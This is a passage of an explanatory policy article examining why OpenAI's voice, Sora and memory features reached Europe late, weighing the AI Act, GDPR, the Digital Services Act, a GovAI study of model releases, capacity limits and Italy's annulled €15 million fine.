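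The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both converses with users and searches the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The stricter duties seem to apply mainly to its search function. For example, Stan writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) that the Digital Services Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when they go on to discuss whom to vote for.

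The designation came too late to explain any of the delays in 2024 and 2025. It could contribute to later delays, particularly for features that involve search, because this law now requires OpenAI to assess risks in the EU but not elsewhere.

Virkkunen defended both the simplification and the stricter oversight at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in September 2026. She said it was important to simplify EU rules and make Europe "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses. She also thought the United States was ending up with similar guardrails, often through court cases. Axios' *EU tech chief* quoted her as saying, "I don't see that this is so like black and white." Elon Musk said at the same event that new things in the EU were "generally default illegal" and that this slowed progress.

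Virkkunen had a point about the guardrails. The Trump administration had set up a voluntary scheme that can give officials access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and Altman confirmed that it had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model. But such a review would delay a model everywhere, so it creates no gap between American and European launch dates. A gap can arise because court cases usually come after a launch, whereas EU duties can apply from the first day a product is on sale in the EU. Even if both places end up with similar safeguards, a company may still find it easier to launch in the United States first.

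## What caused the delays

The AI Act is an unlikely cause of some of the delays, because they ended before its obligations began or happened in countries where it does not apply.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its first duties applied only from 2 February 2025. These were bans on certain uses of AI and a duty to make sure staff understand the technology, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. The duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all the waits in this table had ended.

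| Product | AI Act duties in force during the wait | Waiting countries outside the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode | None | UK (4 days), Switzerland (28 days) |
| Sora | None until 2 February 2025, then the bans and the staff duty | UK and Switzerland (81 days) |
| Memory, 2025 version | The bans and the staff duty | UK and Switzerland (28 to 29 days) |

Companies prepare for laws in advance, so the AI Act could have caused delays even before it applied. Commentators proposed a specific link between the Act and the delay of the voice feature.

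### Advanced Voice Mode and the ban on inferring emotions

When OpenAI left Europe out of the voice launch, press reports pointed to Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which bans some systems that infer people's emotions. This explanation was plausible because the model behind the feature works directly with the sound of a person's voice. One user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Why is Advanced Voice Mode available for Edu and Enterprise in Europe*, wrote that the feature was forbidden because it "detects emotions".

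The EU AI Act's ban covers only inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). It never applied to someone chatting to ChatGPT at home. The system also has to use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Detecting that someone is whispering or has raised their voice does not count unless the system uses that to infer an emotion. Emotion recognition elsewhere is "high-risk" but legal, according to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The high-risk rules do not apply yet.

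European organisations got Advanced Voice Mode about three weeks before Plus subscribers, which counts against even a more plausible version of the theory. FPF considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also detects mood. People use ChatGPT at work, so OpenAI's lawyers might have worried about the same thing. But that would have been a reason to release the feature to individuals and hold it back from employers and universities.

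OpenAI also launched in the EU before the law became clearer. The launch was in October 2024, more than three months before the ban applied, and the Commission published its guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines explain that the ban protects workers, not customers, so a call centre may track a caller's emotions.

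Taylor Wessing mentions reports that OpenAI had blamed the AI Act, though the firm found the connection "somewhat ambiguous". When TechRadar asked OpenAI, the company denied that the Act was the cause, saying it had not been "enacted yet". The Act had been enacted, but none of its duties applied yet. OpenAI said that some parts of the world "require additional external reviews" before a launch, to check that a feature "aligns with local requirements".

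OpenAI did not tell TechRadar who the reviewers were or which requirements it meant. Data protection law is the best candidate, because the EEA, the UK and Switzerland all have such a law and recordings of people's voices are personal data. Under the GDPR, companies must consult the regulator if their own assessment finds a high risk that they can't reduce, but they don't need its approval for every new product.

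Data protection could also explain why organisations got access first. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, it generally takes on the main legal responsibility for their personal data, and OpenAI handles the data on the employer's instructions. For individual subscribers, OpenAI carries that responsibility itself.

The wording of the law can't fully explain the delays, though, because British subscribers waited 4 days and EU subscribers 28 under nearly the same text. One possible reason for the difference is that they have different regulators. It is harder to explain why Switzerland, which has its own law and its own regulator, got the feature on the same day as the EU. OpenAI may find it easier to treat Switzerland as part of the EEA.

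### Sora and the rules on online content

OpenAI was more specific about Sora, blaming the online safety and content moderation rules it had mentioned to Hersey. That description fits the DSA in the EU and the Online Safety Act in the UK. Unlike the AI Act, these rules account for Britain's 81-day wait, but they don't account for Switzerland's, because neither law applies there.

The AI Act's rule on marking AI-generated content, one of its most relevant parts for a video generator, came too late to have delayed Sora's launch in Europe. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, months before the December deadline that FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives for existing systems.

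It is also unclear what OpenAI did during the 81 days. Techzine's *Sora is now available in the EU, was patience a virtue?* reported that the European version appeared to be the same as the American one, and doubted that the AI Act was the obstacle. If the versions were the same, OpenAI did not spend the time building a safer Sora for Europeans. It may have spent it on risk assessments and procedures for handling complaints, which users wouldn't notice. But the versions would probably also be the same if Europe had simply been a low priority. OpenAI's explanation fits the pattern of countries where Sora was delayed better than any other, but it is still the company's own account.

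### Memory and data protection

The strongest evidence about what delayed the memory feature is how it differed in Europe. Users in Europe had to opt in to both the 2025 upgrade and the lighter version for free users, while people elsewhere who already used memory got them automatically.

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's memory feature in Europe are the kind a company would make to satisfy data protection law. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data by default, and a system that goes through someone's old chats will probably find information about their health, politics or love life, some of which the law protects more strictly. The AI Act doesn't specifically ban chatbots that remember their users. It also doesn't apply in the UK or Switzerland, where OpenAI made the same changes.

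OpenAI held back the 2024 version of memory in South Korea as well as in Europe. EU law does not apply in South Korea, but the country has a strict data protection law of its own.

The lighter version also reached Europe on the same day as everywhere else. By then OpenAI had already launched the fuller upgrade there, so it presumably had much less left to work out. This suggests that some of the legal work has to be done only once, and that later versions of a feature need not be late. The 2026 version is not a counterexample, because OpenAI launched it only in the United States.

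### A study of 375 model releases

The best evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's three products is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers recorded which models reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

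GovAI found that 11% of the releases were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK. This makes 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three have no stated main cause.

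Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers trained models on personal data. Image, audio and live video features seemed to face more trouble than text features, which matches OpenAI's record well. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had caused a delay.

The gap between the EU and the UK is perhaps the most interesting result, because their data protection laws are so similar. GovAI thinks the gap probably arose because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If that is right, the EU could shorten some delays by having regulators answer companies' questions sooner, without rewriting the GDPR.

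It is less certain how much of this applies to OpenAI. GovAI's summary gives no separate rate for OpenAI, but it must have been lower than Meta's, which was the highest of the four companies, with about 26% of releases late or missing in the EU. Meta's problems were also somewhat different. It held back an upgrade to its Llama model in 2024 after the Irish regulator intervened over its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, according to Taylor Wessing. The issue with memory is what a finished product does with its users' conversations.

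The study also counts models, while OpenAI's late launches were mostly features. A new version of memory that runs on an existing model, for example, would not normally count as a release. GovAI found that no publicly released model was late or missing in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026, but users in the EEA waited 52 days for the file library that OpenAI launched in March.

The judgements about causes are also open to bias, because public sources on why a company delayed a product may well include the company's own statements, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation. If some of the 56 cases rest on such statements, the study is not fully independent evidence for OpenAI's side. However, companies had just as much reason to blame the AI Act, and GovAI still found little evidence that it caused delays.

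That finding could change, because the study covers only ten months in which developers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act, and no period in which the Commission could fine them. The Commission can now fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact* (Nachez). *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a warning from GovAI's researchers that enforcement could create barriers later.

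Some coverage went further than the evidence. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, an article by Markeviciute syndicated by Euronews, opens with the claim that EU rules are "stalling AI adoption", but GovAI measured when models were released, not how many people used them. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, was more modest in the same article. He wanted policymakers to treat delays as one factor when they design and apply AI rules.

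### Causes outside EU law

OpenAI sometimes lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants a product. In September 2026, about a week after launching its GPT-6 Astra model, it stopped selling new subscriptions to the $200 tier of ChatGPT Pro because of demand (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*).

A capacity shortage like this is a good reason to release a product in stages, but it doesn't explain why Europe would come last. OpenAI released the 2025 memory upgrade almost everywhere except Europe, which a shortage alone is unlikely to explain. Limited capacity and regulation can together delay a European launch, however, because a company that can't launch everywhere at once has reason to wait in countries where it still has legal work to finish.

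Astra also posed a problem for the many European organisations that want a supplier to process their data inside the EU. Microsoft's Foundry, a service through which businesses use AI models, offers "data zones" for this purpose, but in September all six of Astra's were American. Customers could choose a region such as France or Germany only with a "global" deployment, which allows Microsoft to process the data anywhere in its network. Constantin found no paid option that kept Astra inside the EU boundary.

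Europeans could use the model, but a bank or hospital that insisted on having its data processed in the EU could not. For that customer, the effect was much the same as a late launch. The direct cause was where Microsoft and OpenAI had made the model available. EU law probably contributed indirectly, because it is one reason customers want their data to stay in Europe.

The American government has also slowed OpenAI down. In June 2026 it asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, and was the first of its kind to an American AI company. In August, OpenAI itself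 paused Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

Neither case helps explain the delays of 2024 and 2025, and both affected Americans as well as Europeans. But they weaken the idea that companies can launch whatever they like in the United States. GovAI notes that American export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models, and suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

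Taylor Wessing suggests that technology companies may also have "more strategic reasons" for holding products back. OpenAI might, for example, delay a popular feature to put pressure on Brussels, though there is no direct evidence that it has done so. Delay can also be expensive. According to the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), developers earn back much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up.

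That argument is weaker for features than for models. Voice, Sora and memory were included in existing subscriptions, and few Europeans are likely to have cancelled over a four-week wait, so OpenAI had little to lose by being cautious, whatever its motives.

### What a delay costs

The delays did little harm to most users. For nearly three months, European Plus subscribers paid for a plan that included Sora in America but not in Europe. That was annoying, particularly for people who make videos for a living, but Techzine thought that two months without Sora seemed "surmountable". The longest wait that GovAI reports for the best model at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though developers in the EU could build on that model from the first day.

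The harm from repeated delays is harder to dismiss. Someone who always gets new features a month or two late has less time to learn them. The 64-day wait for dots, OpenAI's cloud-based agents, may matter more than the wait for Sora if such agents do people's work. All three main products did reach Europe, though, and a permanent refusal to launch would be far worse than any of these delays.

Techzine suggests that European developers may be worse off than European users. OpenAI can launch in America, earn money and find its mistakes while it prepares for Europe, whereas a start-up in Paris has to comply with EU rules before it can launch in its home market.

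### Italy's €15 million fine

OpenAI's caution depends partly on what might happen if it launched too early, and the best evidence comes from Italy. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it back about four weeks later. On 2 November 2024, the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. It published the decision on 20 December, while Europeans were waiting for Sora.

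The Garante accused OpenAI of training its models on personal data without a legal basis, explaining too little in its privacy policy and failing to check users' ages. It also said OpenAI had not properly reported a data breach or run an information campaign the Garante had ordered. OpenAI argued that the decision undermined Italy's ambitions in AI, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15m fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024).

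OpenAI challenged the fine, and the Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator in cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, so the court ruled that the case should have gone to Ireland. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the accusations. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, a timeline of the case, lists no appeal by the Garante.

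Ireland may not be able to act either. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that the Irish regulator has power over the conduct, which took place in 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI had any base in Ireland. If the regulator lacks that power, nobody could punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT in Europe.

This was the only final GDPR decision that any European authority had made about the launch of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The legal risk looks very low judged by the fines that still stand, but OpenAI couldn't have known that when it held back voice, Sora and memory. The Garante had sent it formal objections in January 2024, and the annulment came ten months after the last of those three products reached Europe.

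Being forced to change or suspend a product was also a bigger risk than a fine. Within weeks of the Italian block, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its AI training on Europeans' posts for nearly a year, and went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on theirs. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts these as successes for the regulators, and none of them required a fine. A company about to launch a feature that reads people's old conversations has good reason to talk to the regulator first, because it might otherwise have to switch the feature off again.
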